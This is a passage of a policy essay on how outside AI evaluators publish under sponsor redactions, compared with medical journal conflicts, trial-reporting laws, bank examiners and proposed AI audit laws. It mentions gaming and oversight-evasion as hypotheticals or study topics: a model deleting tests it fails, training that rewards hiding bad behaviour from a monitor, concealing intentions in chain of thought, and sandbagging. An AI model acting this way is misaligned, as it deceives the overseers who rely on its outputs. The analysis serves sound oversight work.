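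In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was investigating. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

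The safety reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that had sped up Anthropic's research would help anyone trying to catch up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which passages it would have removed for safety alone. Anthropic could have labelled each removal as commercial, safety-related or both, and let METR comment on the labels, as it had in March.

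METR had a right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, shows how METR used this right. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It said the table or other explanations in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it couldn't describe some of them clearly without revealing what had been redacted. It also acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

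Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true of some of it, but METR described the evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. For example, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of those obstacles, so outside experts couldn't examine the evidence on a question where a second opinion would have been especially useful.

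Anthropic could let a second evaluator read all 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and publish a short statement on whether it agrees with METR. This would make no more secrets public, and two independent readings would deserve more trust than one. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report, which would give lawmakers the evidence even if Anthropic objected. But companies might be less willing to let evaluators write such reports if they expected Congress to demand them.

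### Publishing what employees say

Some important facts aren't in any document the evaluator can see. If an employee mentions one in an interview, the evaluator has to decide whether it can rely on that person's memory. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI requires either independent proof of such facts or OpenAI's formal attestation.

In an invented example of how these terms would apply, Apollo is assessing OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage its models to subvert the controls on them. An engineer tells Apollo that for nine days in June, a scoring program gave a model extra reward whenever the monitor raised no alarm. If so, the model could have earned the reward by behaving well or by learning to hide bad behaviour.

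Apollo finds the program in the training records, with dates, so it can now publish the finding without relying on the engineer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the scoring formula as a trade secret, but the agreement doesn't let OpenAI remove the finding merely because it is embarrassing. The published version might read: "For nine days, training rewarded a model when the monitor raised no alarm."

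If the records fall outside Apollo's agreed access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest. OpenAI might reply that the program ran for nine days but affected the model's training for only six, because engineers spent the first three testing it. Apollo could then publish the correct figure and attribute it to OpenAI. The requirement would have prevented the engineer's honest mistake.

If OpenAI refused to attest to the fact about how it rewarded the model, Apollo couldn't publish the engineer's account. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to attest to a fact about how it rewarded the model, and that Apollo therefore couldn't confirm the claim about training. Readers wouldn't know whether the engineer was mistaken, the fact was a trade secret, or OpenAI disliked it. Apollo shouldn't write that it "found no evidence" of a problem, because it had heard some evidence that it wasn't allowed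 to use.

A request for attestation may also reveal who spoke, especially since OpenAI approves the people Apollo interviews. Apollo could reduce this risk by sending one list of 20 questions, most of them routine, instead of asking about the scoring program the day after the interview.

METR uses a similar list, called an assurance checklist, to ask a company to confirm assumptions that METR can't easily test, such as that nobody trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. For the 2025 sabotage review, METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers. This safeguard takes little effort, and it allows an employee who knows that an answer is wrong to object. METR also got permission to check the answers in private interviews, but it had done only one by the time it published.

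The same review shows why an attestation needs checking even when the company is honest. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator should therefore ask how the sponsor knows an answer is true and who checked it, and leave time for corrections.

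### What "no effect on our conclusions" means

Sato said that OpenAI's redactions to METR's GPT-5 report had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone. Readers who trust METR can infer that OpenAI didn't make it soften the report, but not that the public version contains enough evidence to support the conclusions. METR had read everything before the redactions, so its opinion could have stayed the same even if OpenAI had redacted all the evidence.

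OpenAI removed some of the evidence, including details of the assurance checklist and extracts from GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. It also says that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This does not contradict Sato, and the public report still described both kinds of evidence, but readers had less of the material they would need to check METR's judgement.

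METR's statement about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report is more informative. METR wrote that the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions, which suggests that it would probably have reached much the same view without that information. But the statement covers only the five marked passages. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether each answer should have been public.

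In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Readers can check both reasons, so they don't have to take the conclusion on trust even though Anthropic's evidence was private.

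An evaluator can make its statement more useful by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the secret material to read the redacted report and write down what it supports and how confident they are. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a model is safe to release and the colleague is only 60% sure, the report should give both figures and name the missing evidence that explains the gap. The comparison would take perhaps a day, and the evaluator should do it while it can still ask the sponsor to restore a passage.

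## Publishing through journals and company documents

Once the evaluator has settled the redactions, it still needs somewhere to publish. At a scientific journal, an editor decides whether the report appears, and many readers take acceptance as a sign of quality. The interests of the editor and the journal's owner matter as well as the author's.

Suppose a fire safety magazine publishes laboratory tests and sells reprints of individual articles. A manufacturer whose 50 alarms all sounded might order 20,000 reprints at $2 each to give to builders. Smith (2005), in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*, puts the profit margin on reprints at about 70%. At that margin, the order would earn the magazine $28,000. If the article reported that 6 of the 50 alarms had failed to sound, the manufacturer would order none. The magazine therefore earns more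 when it publishes good results, even if its editor never thinks about reprints.

### What journals earn from company trials

Medical journals sell reprints on a much larger scale. Merck paid the *New England Journal of Medicine* $836,000 for about a million reprints of one Vioxx trial, according to *Relationships among commercial practices and author conflicts of interest in biomedical publishing* (Graham, Majdik and colleagues, 2020).

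Andreas Lundh, who later led Cochrane's review of industry sponsorship, studied how much journals gain from industry-supported trials. For *Conflicts of Interest at Medical Journals* (Lundh, Barbateskovic et al., 2010), he and his colleagues examined 1,353 randomised trials that six leading general medical journals published in 1996–97 and 2005–06. They recorded who had supported each trial, counted how often other articles cited it, and calculated how far each journal's impact factor would fall without the industry-supported trials. The impact factor is the average number of citations in one year to the articles a journal published in the previous two years, and editors want it to rise. The team also asked each journal what share of its income came from reprints.

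| Journal | Trials with full or partial industry support, 2005–06 | Fall in impact factor without them | Income from reprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* | 78% | 15% | Not disclosed |
| *The Lancet* | 57% | 6% | 41% |
| *JAMA* | 55% | 5% | Not disclosed |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 53% | 4% | Not disclosed |
| *Archives of Internal Medicine* | 44% | 4% | Not disclosed |
| *BMJ* | 27% | 1% | 3% |

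In 2005–06, trials supported only by industry received at least 1.5 times as many citations as trials without industry support, and more than twice as many in three of the journals. *The Lancet* sold 11.5 million reprints in those two years, and the *BMJ* sold just under a million.

The four American journals did not disclose their income. The editors of *JAMA*, *NEJM* and *Archives* said that doing so was against their policy, and the publisher of *Annals* declined for similar reasons, so Lundh and colleagues used the owners' tax filings. The American Medical Association, which owned *JAMA* and *Archives*, received 12% of its publishing income from reprints and 53% from advertising. Those figures cover all of its publications, so *JAMA*'s share from reprints could have been higher. These journals require authors to disclose their financial ties, and readers could reasonably expect the same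 of the journals. The income figures are 20 years old, and reprints may matter less since doctors began reading articles online.

### Whether the money affects editors' choices

Even an editor with no interest in money would want to print company trials, because they are often large and test treatments that many doctors use. Handel, Patel and colleagues (2012), in *High reprint orders in medical journals and pharmaceutical industry funding*, compared the most reprinted articles in seven British journals with other articles from the same period. The odds that a drug company had funded the article were 8.6 times as high for the heavily reprinted ones. A contributor to a forum in the marketing magazine MM+M (2012) found this unsurprising, because doctors want to read large, well-designed trials. The study does not show why editors accepted the articles.

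*NEJM* may also print the most company trials because it receives the most. Lundh and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't tell whether the money affected any editorial decision. The share of trials with only industry support fell or stayed level at all six journals between the two periods, which appears to support the journals. But trials with mixed support became more common, and with those included, the share with some industry support rose from 50% to 57% at *The Lancet* and from 66% to 78% at *NEJM*.

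Another part of the defence is that the publisher handles the money and the editor never sees it. Smith, who was an editor at the *BMJ* for almost 25 years, doubts that this separation holds. He says editors increasingly answer for their journals' budgets, and one might have to choose between publishing a trial worth $100,000 in profit and firing a colleague. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, has described companies that offered to buy many reprints and sometimes threatened to withdraw a paper if the reviewers were too critical. Marcovitch (2010), in *Editors, Publishers, Impact Factors, and Reprint Income*, adds that editors are only as independent as the owner permits, and that owners have dismissed editors of *NEJM* and the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. He has also heard editors argue for accepting a paper because others would cite it often. These accounts come from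 people who know the business well, but they don't show how often such pressure succeeds.

Graham and colleagues looked for a link between journals' commercial income and authors' financial ties across 128,781 articles in 159 journals. They used software to find ties in the authors' disclosure statements, and checked whether each journal's website offered reprints or advertising. In samples of 1,000 articles, 9.2% of those in journals with commercial income had an author with a declared tie, compared with 6.4% in journals without it. When the researchers considered the types of income together, only reprints predicted more author ties, by a factor of 2.81 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.6).

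This fits Smith's view that advertising is the less corrupting kind of income, because readers can see an advertisement and discount it. But the study is weak evidence that reprints influence editors, because a journal that prints many drug trials will have more authors with company ties and more reprints to sell even if money doesn't affect its editors' decisions. Advertisers can also punish a journal by withdrawing their business. *Annals* lost an estimated $1 million to $1.5 million in advertising after it published a study that criticised drug advertisements.

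A better test would compare a journal's accepted papers with its rejected ones, but only the journals have those records. If company trials were accepted more often than equally large and careful trials with public funding, that would be hard to explain without the income journals get from company trials. At least one journal, *JAMA*, has risked this income. It kept its rule on independent statistical analysis for eight years even though it printed fewer company trials after introducing the rule, as Wager and colleagues found.

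### Payments to the editors themselves

Many journal editors are practising doctors who also take money directly from companies. American law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and a public database called Open Payments lists them. Liu, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Payments by US pharmaceutical and medical device manufacturers*, searched the database for 713 editors of 52 influential American journals. In 2014, 50.6% of them received a personal payment, such as a consulting fee or a meal, and 19.5% received research money.

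The mean personal payment was $28,136, but the median was $11, because nearly half of the editors received nothing, many others received little, and a few received a great deal. The median was $7,207 for editors of endocrinology journals and zero for editors of the leading general journals. Reporting only that half of all editors take industry money would make the typical conflict of interest sound larger than it is, and reporting only the median would leave out the largest conflicts.

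*Conflicts of interest of editors of medical journals* (Haque, Minhajuddin and colleagues, 2018) found that 46% of 703 editors at 60 journals received payments. The median total among those paid was $4,364 in a year, and almost half received more than $5,000. Later figures are similar. According to *Health Care Industry Payments to Editorial Board Members of Major Neurosurgery Journals*, companies paid 342 of 634 board members (54%) at ten journals between 2017 and 2022.

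Liu's team also found that editors tended to receive more than other doctors in their specialty. The University of Toronto's *Financial ties of medical journal editors should be disclosed* (2017) takes this as a sign that companies seek editors out for their influence. That may be true, but editors are often prominent researchers whom companies would want to hire anyway. The paper also says it would be difficult to prove that a payment led to a particular decision.

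Readers usually don't know about these ties, so they can't allow for them. Liu's team spent up to five minutes on each journal's website looking for its policy on editors' conflicts of interest, and found one for 17 of the 52. Every journal relied on editors to report their own ties. Haque's team found policies at 34 of their 60 journals, but only 7 of those published the editors' declarations, and only 2 gave amounts.

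Even ethics journals rarely disclose their editors' conflicts of interest. Faggion (2025), in *The disclosure of potential conflicts of interest among editors*, checked the websites of 82 ethics journals in late 2024 and found that two had published a statement, each covering only an editor-in-chief. Ethics journals probably attract less company money than cardiology journals, so the missing statements may conceal few financial conflicts, but editors can have other kinds. Faggion cites a study of more than 100,000 articles in *PLOS ONE*, which found that papers often moved through the editorial process faster when the editor had previously written with one of the authors.

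Disclosure would not remove the conflict, and Graham and colleagues cite evidence that it can backfire. Readers may trust a person more for disclosing a conflict, and that person may then feel free to be less careful. An alternative is to choose editors without such ties. Almashat (2015) argues for this in *Medical Journal Editors’ Conflicts of Interest Largely Undisclosed* and notes that most of the ten journals with the highest impact factors already seemed to do it. This would be harder for a small specialty journal, because most of the experts it needs may have worked with companies.

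### Sponsored supplements, guest editors and an imitation journal

Drug companies often pay for journal supplements, which are extra issues on one subject. In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline funded a supplement of *Psychopharmacology Bulletin* about ten years' experience with its antidepressant paroxetine. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, well-known psychiatrists discussed the drug's use for conditions from depression to premenstrual disorder, but nothing in the issue explained what part the company or a medical writing firm had played in producing and approving the articles.

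A sponsor can make its product look good in a supplement like this without falsifying anything. It can choose a subject on which the product does well, and the journal's name gives the articles credibility. ICMJE, the medical journal editors' committee, therefore wants the journal's editor to control the choice of authors, reviewers and content. ICMJE's *Supplements, Theme Issues, and Special Series* opposes any editing by the funder and requires the introduction to state who had the idea, who paid and which of the funder's products the articles cover. It also says that readers must be able to tell a supplement's pages from the journal's ordinary ones.

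The same rules apply when a journal hands an issue to a guest editor. Guest editors usually know the subject well, but they have less to lose than the permanent editor if the journal's reputation suffers. Faggion describes a case in which a senior guest editor asked researchers who had submitted a paper to add someone from the editor's own institution as an author. The researchers withdrew the paper instead. No company was involved, which shows that an editor can misuse the power to select papers for reasons other than money.

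From 2002 to 2005, the Australian office of the publisher Elsevier produced the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, which Merck paid for and which was made to look like a scientific journal. It contained no original research. It carried reprinted articles and short reviews, most of them favourable to Merck's drugs Vioxx and Fosamax. In May 2009, Grant reported in *Elsevier published 6 fake journals* that the two issues *The Scientist* had obtained did not mention Merck's sponsorship.

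Elsevier first admitted to six such titles and called the practice unacceptable. A month later it listed nine, according to Grant's *Elsevier tweaks custom pub rules*, but said that only the bone and joint title had a single undisclosed sponsor. It said the others had sold marked advertisements to several drug companies, which had some say over the content, though less than Merck. *The Scientist* had not seen copies of the other eight, so this milder account relies on Elsevier's own inquiry. Each issue typically went to between 2,000 and 10,000 Australian family doctors. Elsevier had also registered 13 more titles that it never printed.

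Merck could have mailed the same articles to the same doctors under its own name. The imitation journal added only the appearance that an independent editor had picked them.

### What the editors' committee asks for

ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data, or with their ability to analyse the data and publish when and where they choose. A published article should explain the sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, and whether the sponsor restricted the authors' right to submit the report. The journal may ask to see the contract in confidence.

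Editors' power to ask for the contract matters because authors often leave such restrictions out of their articles, as the comparison of protocols with published articles showed. An editor who has read the contract can check the author's statement against it. But the rules don't require editors to ask, and readers never see the contract even when an editor does.

In its 2001 statement, ICMJE accepted that a sponsor should be able to review a manuscript for a set period, such as 30 to 60 days. In January 2026, it revised its guidance on sponsor agreements and added a section on access to data (ICMJE, 2026). Under the revised guidance, research agreements should expressly give authors access to the data, and in a joint study at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. The Meta election studies, which left the raw data on individual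 users to Meta's staff, might have had trouble meeting that condition.

Editors should also withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest, and regularly publish statements of their own ties and those of their staff. ICMJE asks for these statements but doesn't specify their form. Faggion complains about the lack of clear instructions, which may help to explain why so few journals publish the statements. Almashat cites a 2013 study of 399 leading biomedical journals, of which 90% required disclosure from authors and less than 40% required it from editors.

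Nobody outside a journal enforces these rules. ICMJE wrote them for its member journals, and many others say they follow them. Of the 82 ethics journals Faggion studied, 53 said they did. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) states that the committee "has no authority to monitor or enforce" use of the rules by non-member journals. The committee used to publish a list of journals that claimed to follow the rules, but stopped in April 2025 because many of them did not and it had no way to check.

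Journal rules can help an evaluator negotiate its contract, though it can't count on a journal to detect bad terms. Before signing, the evaluator can tell the sponsor that it hopes to publish in a journal that may ask to see the contract and that advises authors against sponsor vetoes. A sponsor that wants the journal's prestige then has a reason to give up the veto. The argument fails if the sponsor would be just as happy to publish the result itself.

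### When the sponsor is also the publisher

AI companies usually publish outside evaluators' results in their own documents. The company that issues a system card also makes the model, arranges the outside tests, decides which results to include and edits the summary. Nobody outside the company can refuse to publish the card, whereas a medical journal's editor can reject a drug company's article even if the journal depends on that company's money.

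Suppose five outside teams test a model before launch, and four find nothing alarming. The fifth finds that in 64 of 200 cases where the model couldn't repair a program, it deleted the test that exposed the fault. The company gives each of the first four teams a paragraph in the system card and writes that a fifth "identified behaviour that we have since improved". Every sentence is true, but readers don't learn how common the behaviour was or whether the fifth team tested the improvement. The company could also leave the fifth team out, and readers would have no reason to suspect that a result was missing.

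Companies don't always choose this way. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that outside testers had not seen the final model, which weakened the evidence in its favour. A system card also reaches readers on launch day, and readers know it isn't independent. Smith's point about advertisements applies, since readers can discount what a company writes about its own product. They are less likely to discount it when the company names a respected evaluator, because their trust in the evaluator may extend to the company's summary of the evaluator's work.

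A contract can limit the sponsor's power to choose which findings to publish. The evaluator could ask for this clause: "If the sponsor mentions the evaluation in public, it will print the evaluator's own summary of up to 300 words, unchanged, and link to the evaluator's report." The sponsor may object that a late summary could hold up a launch. If the summary is late, the sponsor could state in the system card only that the evaluation is under way, and add the summary when it arrives.

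That clause protects one evaluator's findings but doesn't help with evaluations that the sponsor never mentions. For those, the system card would need to list every outside evaluation that began before launch, with the evaluator's name, the subject and the reason for leaving out any result. If an evaluator doesn't want to be named, the company can list the evaluation by subject alone. A single evaluator has little chance of winning this term, because it concerns other people's contracts, but several evaluators could ask for it together.

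Company blogs need one more precaution because a technical post with an abstract, graphs and references can look much like a scientific article. After the Merck affair, Elsevier promised guidelines to keep sponsored publications from being confused with its peer-reviewed journals. An AI company could likewise state at the top of a post who wrote it, who paid for the tests and whether anyone outside the company had reviewed the post.

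### Choosing where to publish

The evaluator can avoid the sponsor's selection by publishing the report itself, but each place has its own weaknesses.

| Place | Who decides what appears | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's system card or blog | The sponsor | Customers see it at launch. | The sponsor can shorten, reword or omit a result. |
| Evaluator's own website | The evaluator, within its contract | The full report can appear at once. | No outsider has to check it first. |
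| Preprint server | The author, after light screening by the server | A dated public copy stays outside both parties' control. | Readers may mistake posting for approval. |
| Peer-reviewed journal or conference | Editors or organisers, with advice from reviewers | Independent experts can demand corrections. | Review can take longer than the model stays in use. |

An evaluator also chooses what appears on its own website, and readers may suspect that it gives more prominence to results its donors or clients would like. The evaluator can reduce this suspicion by listing every evaluation it has completed, including those it is not allowed to describe.

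Peer reviewers can judge the methods and the reasoning, but they normally see only what the sponsor has allowed the evaluator to share. For instance, they could not have examined the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on its research. Smith makes a similar complaint about medicine, where editors see one study at a time and may not know about related ones, so a company can get a misleading selection of good studies through careful review.

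He proposed that journals stop publishing trials. Researchers would instead post each protocol and its results on a regulated website, and journals would print criticism of them. An editor's interests could then affect how much attention a trial got, but not whether anyone could read it. Someone would still have to pay for the website and check what companies posted. The change also wouldn't help an evaluator whose sponsor has the right to approve publication, because that right would cover the website too.

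Some AI research is already public before a conference presents it. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, will present 88 papers in December 2026 that journals have already published. According to NeurIPS (2026), 64 of them come from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The conference gives these papers a larger audience, but anyone could read them beforehand. An evaluator can likewise post its report on its own website and a preprint server on the day the contract allows, then submit it for peer review. Before posting, it should check that the journal or conference accepts work that is already public.

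AI conferences also have disclosure rules. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors to list their funding and any competing interests. It covers third-party support over the 36 months before submission, and an earlier version gave donated graphics processors and cloud computing as examples. Free use of a model would seem to count too. Authors add the statement to the final version after acceptance, so reviewers don't see it before recommending the paper. The organisers check separately for conflicts between authors and reviewers, using profiles that list each person's employers and publications.

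The NeurIPS rule covers funding and competing interests, while the ICMJE rule also covers restrictions on publishing. An author who received no money but gave a company the right to approve the text could conclude that the NeurIPS rule doesn't apply. An evaluator should disclose such a right even if the form doesn't require it.

Company ties are common in AI research. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found at least one industry author on 27.65% of the papers they studied on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. For 2024 alone, the share was more than a third. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, even if its subject doesn't affect the company's business. But they miss academics who rely on a company's grants or free computing, so the true share could be higher or lower.

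Readers can see an employer listed under an author's name, but other ties are easier to leave out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI policy in which five of the seventeen authors did not disclose their ties to companies that future rules might affect. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. Many researchers would have known about these ties, but the lawmakers such an article is written for might not.

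More detailed disclosure is possible. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist that covers research funding, free access to models or computing, past jobs at AI companies, shares in them and relatives who work for them. The checklist requires authors to report these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the work. The authors answered that a public grant had paid about $70 for their use of the models and that no AI company had supported them.

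An evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement could add the contract terms to such a statement: "The company paid no fee but gave us model access worth about $40,000. It reviewed our draft for 14 days and removed two passages. It could not veto publication. One of our six researchers worked there until 2024." The same statement should appear wherever the findings do, including beside the evaluator's summary in the sponsor's system card.

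## Laws and standards that set disclosure terms in advance

An evaluator that insists on publishing may lose work to less demanding competitors, as JAMA may have lost trials through its rule on independent analysis. If a rule requires every sponsor to disclose results, evaluators don't each have to negotiate for disclosure. Suppose a law requires manufacturers to post the number of failures within 30 days of any laboratory test of a smoke alarm. The manufacturer may still argue about naming its supplier, but it can't hide the 6 failures in 50 by hiring a laboratory that agrees to keep results confidential.

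A duty to publish can backfire if testing is voluntary, because a manufacturer that expects a bad result can decide not to test. The duty works better when the sponsor needs the test anyway. Gujarat's plants had to file an audit, and a drug company can't sell a new drug without trials.

### What trial reporting laws took out of the contract

Medical journals were the first to set disclosure terms in advance. From 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) refused to publish new trials unless they had been entered in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. A company couldn't avoid this rule by switching to another leading journal, as it could with JAMA's. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials on the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005.

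Registration makes a trial's existence public, but not its findings. In 2007, the US Congress required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results too, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. They must report how many patients took part, the results for the outcomes they had planned to measure, and the harms. Sponsors can get up to two more years if regulators haven't yet approved the product. Fines for missing the deadline can exceed $10,000 a day.

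The law also requires the sponsor to state in the registry whether an agreement restricts the lead investigator's right to discuss or publish the results. This requirement doesn't weaken any restriction, but readers can quickly check whether one exists. Kasenda and colleagues had to search protocols from six ethics committees for the same information.

Compliance has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The government had not fined anyone, which probably helps explain the low figures. The researchers could count the missing results only because the registry lists the trials and their dates, and nobody can make a similar count for evaluations of AI models.

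The sponsor still designs the trial, chooses the comparison drug and keeps the data on individual patients. It must post the protocol but may first remove trade secrets. The investigators gain no right to publish. If such a law had covered Betty Dong's study, Boots would have had to post her main results within about a year, but it could still have blocked her article explaining them. Doctors would have been much better off with the main results alone in 1991 than with the full article in 1997. A sponsor's legal duty to post results may therefore help readers more than a right to publish that the evaluator is afraid to use.

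### How far the bank examiner comparison goes

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. In Boero's summary of the argument, a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangers in time. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and can question its staff under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. Banks help pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, but they don't pick the examiners or negotiate what the examiners may see.

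Bank examiners tell the public much less than METR can. Their reports and ratings are confidential, and even the bank generally may not reveal them. Regulators say this secrecy keeps banks candid and avoids frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. The main exception is formal enforcement orders, which the agencies normally publish.

Under this system, a confidential finding protects the public only if someone with authority acts on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review the Federal Reserve published the next month. Depositors could not have known about them. The review also found that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems.

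Some of the examiners' methods can be used at AI companies. METR's staff can stay long enough to learn how the company works, and Boero reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

METR doesn't have a bank examiner's legal powers. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and METR can't order it to do anything. An examiner who may not publish can still have the agency act, but METR's only real power is to publish, so redactions are more serious for METR than secrecy is for an examiner. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is closer to bank supervision in its secrecy, but the unpublished results go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board instead of a public authority.

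Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. This is a good reason not to treat the team's reports as a full audit, though six people can answer a few well-chosen questions.

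Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which a bank can't do. According to Boero, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. Having a public body assign the evaluator would at least address the complaint that Anthropic had chosen a sympathetic one. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of its work, but thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations.

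### European and Californian rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to protecting publication. The July 2025 code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks agree to have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate those models. The main exceptions to outside evaluation are when the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, and when the company can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

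Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk worse.

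This is a useful precedent because it specifies the length of the delay, which the AI companies' own announcements in 2026 did not. But it is a promise by the company, not a right of the evaluator, and it covers testing after release. Evaluators who test an unreleased model get less protection. The company must include their reports in what it sends to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, these evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an NDA that makes their results confidential still binds them.

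California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, leaves still more to the contract. As signed in September 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used one evaluator for two days could comply by reporting just that. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Companies may redact what they publish, for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, if they describe and justify the redactions. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but it gives outside evaluators no right to publish their findings.

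### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require outside reviews. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory third-party reviews.

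Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the results. The auditor would have access to all the records and staff it reasonably needed, but the developer could ban it from taking notes or keeping copies, which might make its report hard to defend a year later.

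Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were good enough. It would send each report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the company couldn't get the wording changed before the government saw it. Each report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access.

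Under the bill, the company, not the verifier, would publish the report. It would have 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy, and would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rule. It could remove material only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy or public safety, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. If federal or state law officers thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The verifier couldn't request a review, even though it would know best which conclusion the missing passage supported.

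This would still be a large improvement on most contracts in use, because the company couldn't block the report or conceal its existence from the public. But the bill requires publication only of the regular reports, which could matter in an emergency. Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a company's safeguards are adequate, and the company publishes the report by 31 March. On 20 May, the verifier discovers that the model can evade the safeguards. The verifier must send a supplemental report to the company and the Under Secretary within seven days, but the company doesn't have to publish it. The next regular report might not be due until 1 September, and the public might not see it until 1 October. For about four months, customers could be relying on the March report without knowing that the verifier had withdrawn it.

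The government could intervene during that time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict the model. But the bill exempts reports sent to the government from freedom of information requests, which Paludan-Müller and colleagues used to obtain the Danish trial documents. The simplest fix would be to require a public notice, within days, that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. The notice could leave out how the model evades the safeguards.

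The bill would let each company choose its own licensed verifier, which could reward leniency as it did in Gujarat. It would discourage leniency by putting a verifier's licence at risk if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. That might persuade more organisations to do the work, but it would also reduce the penalty for carelessness. The immunity wouldn't apply if the company sued the verifier for revealing a secret, which is the lawsuit an evaluator is more likely to fear.

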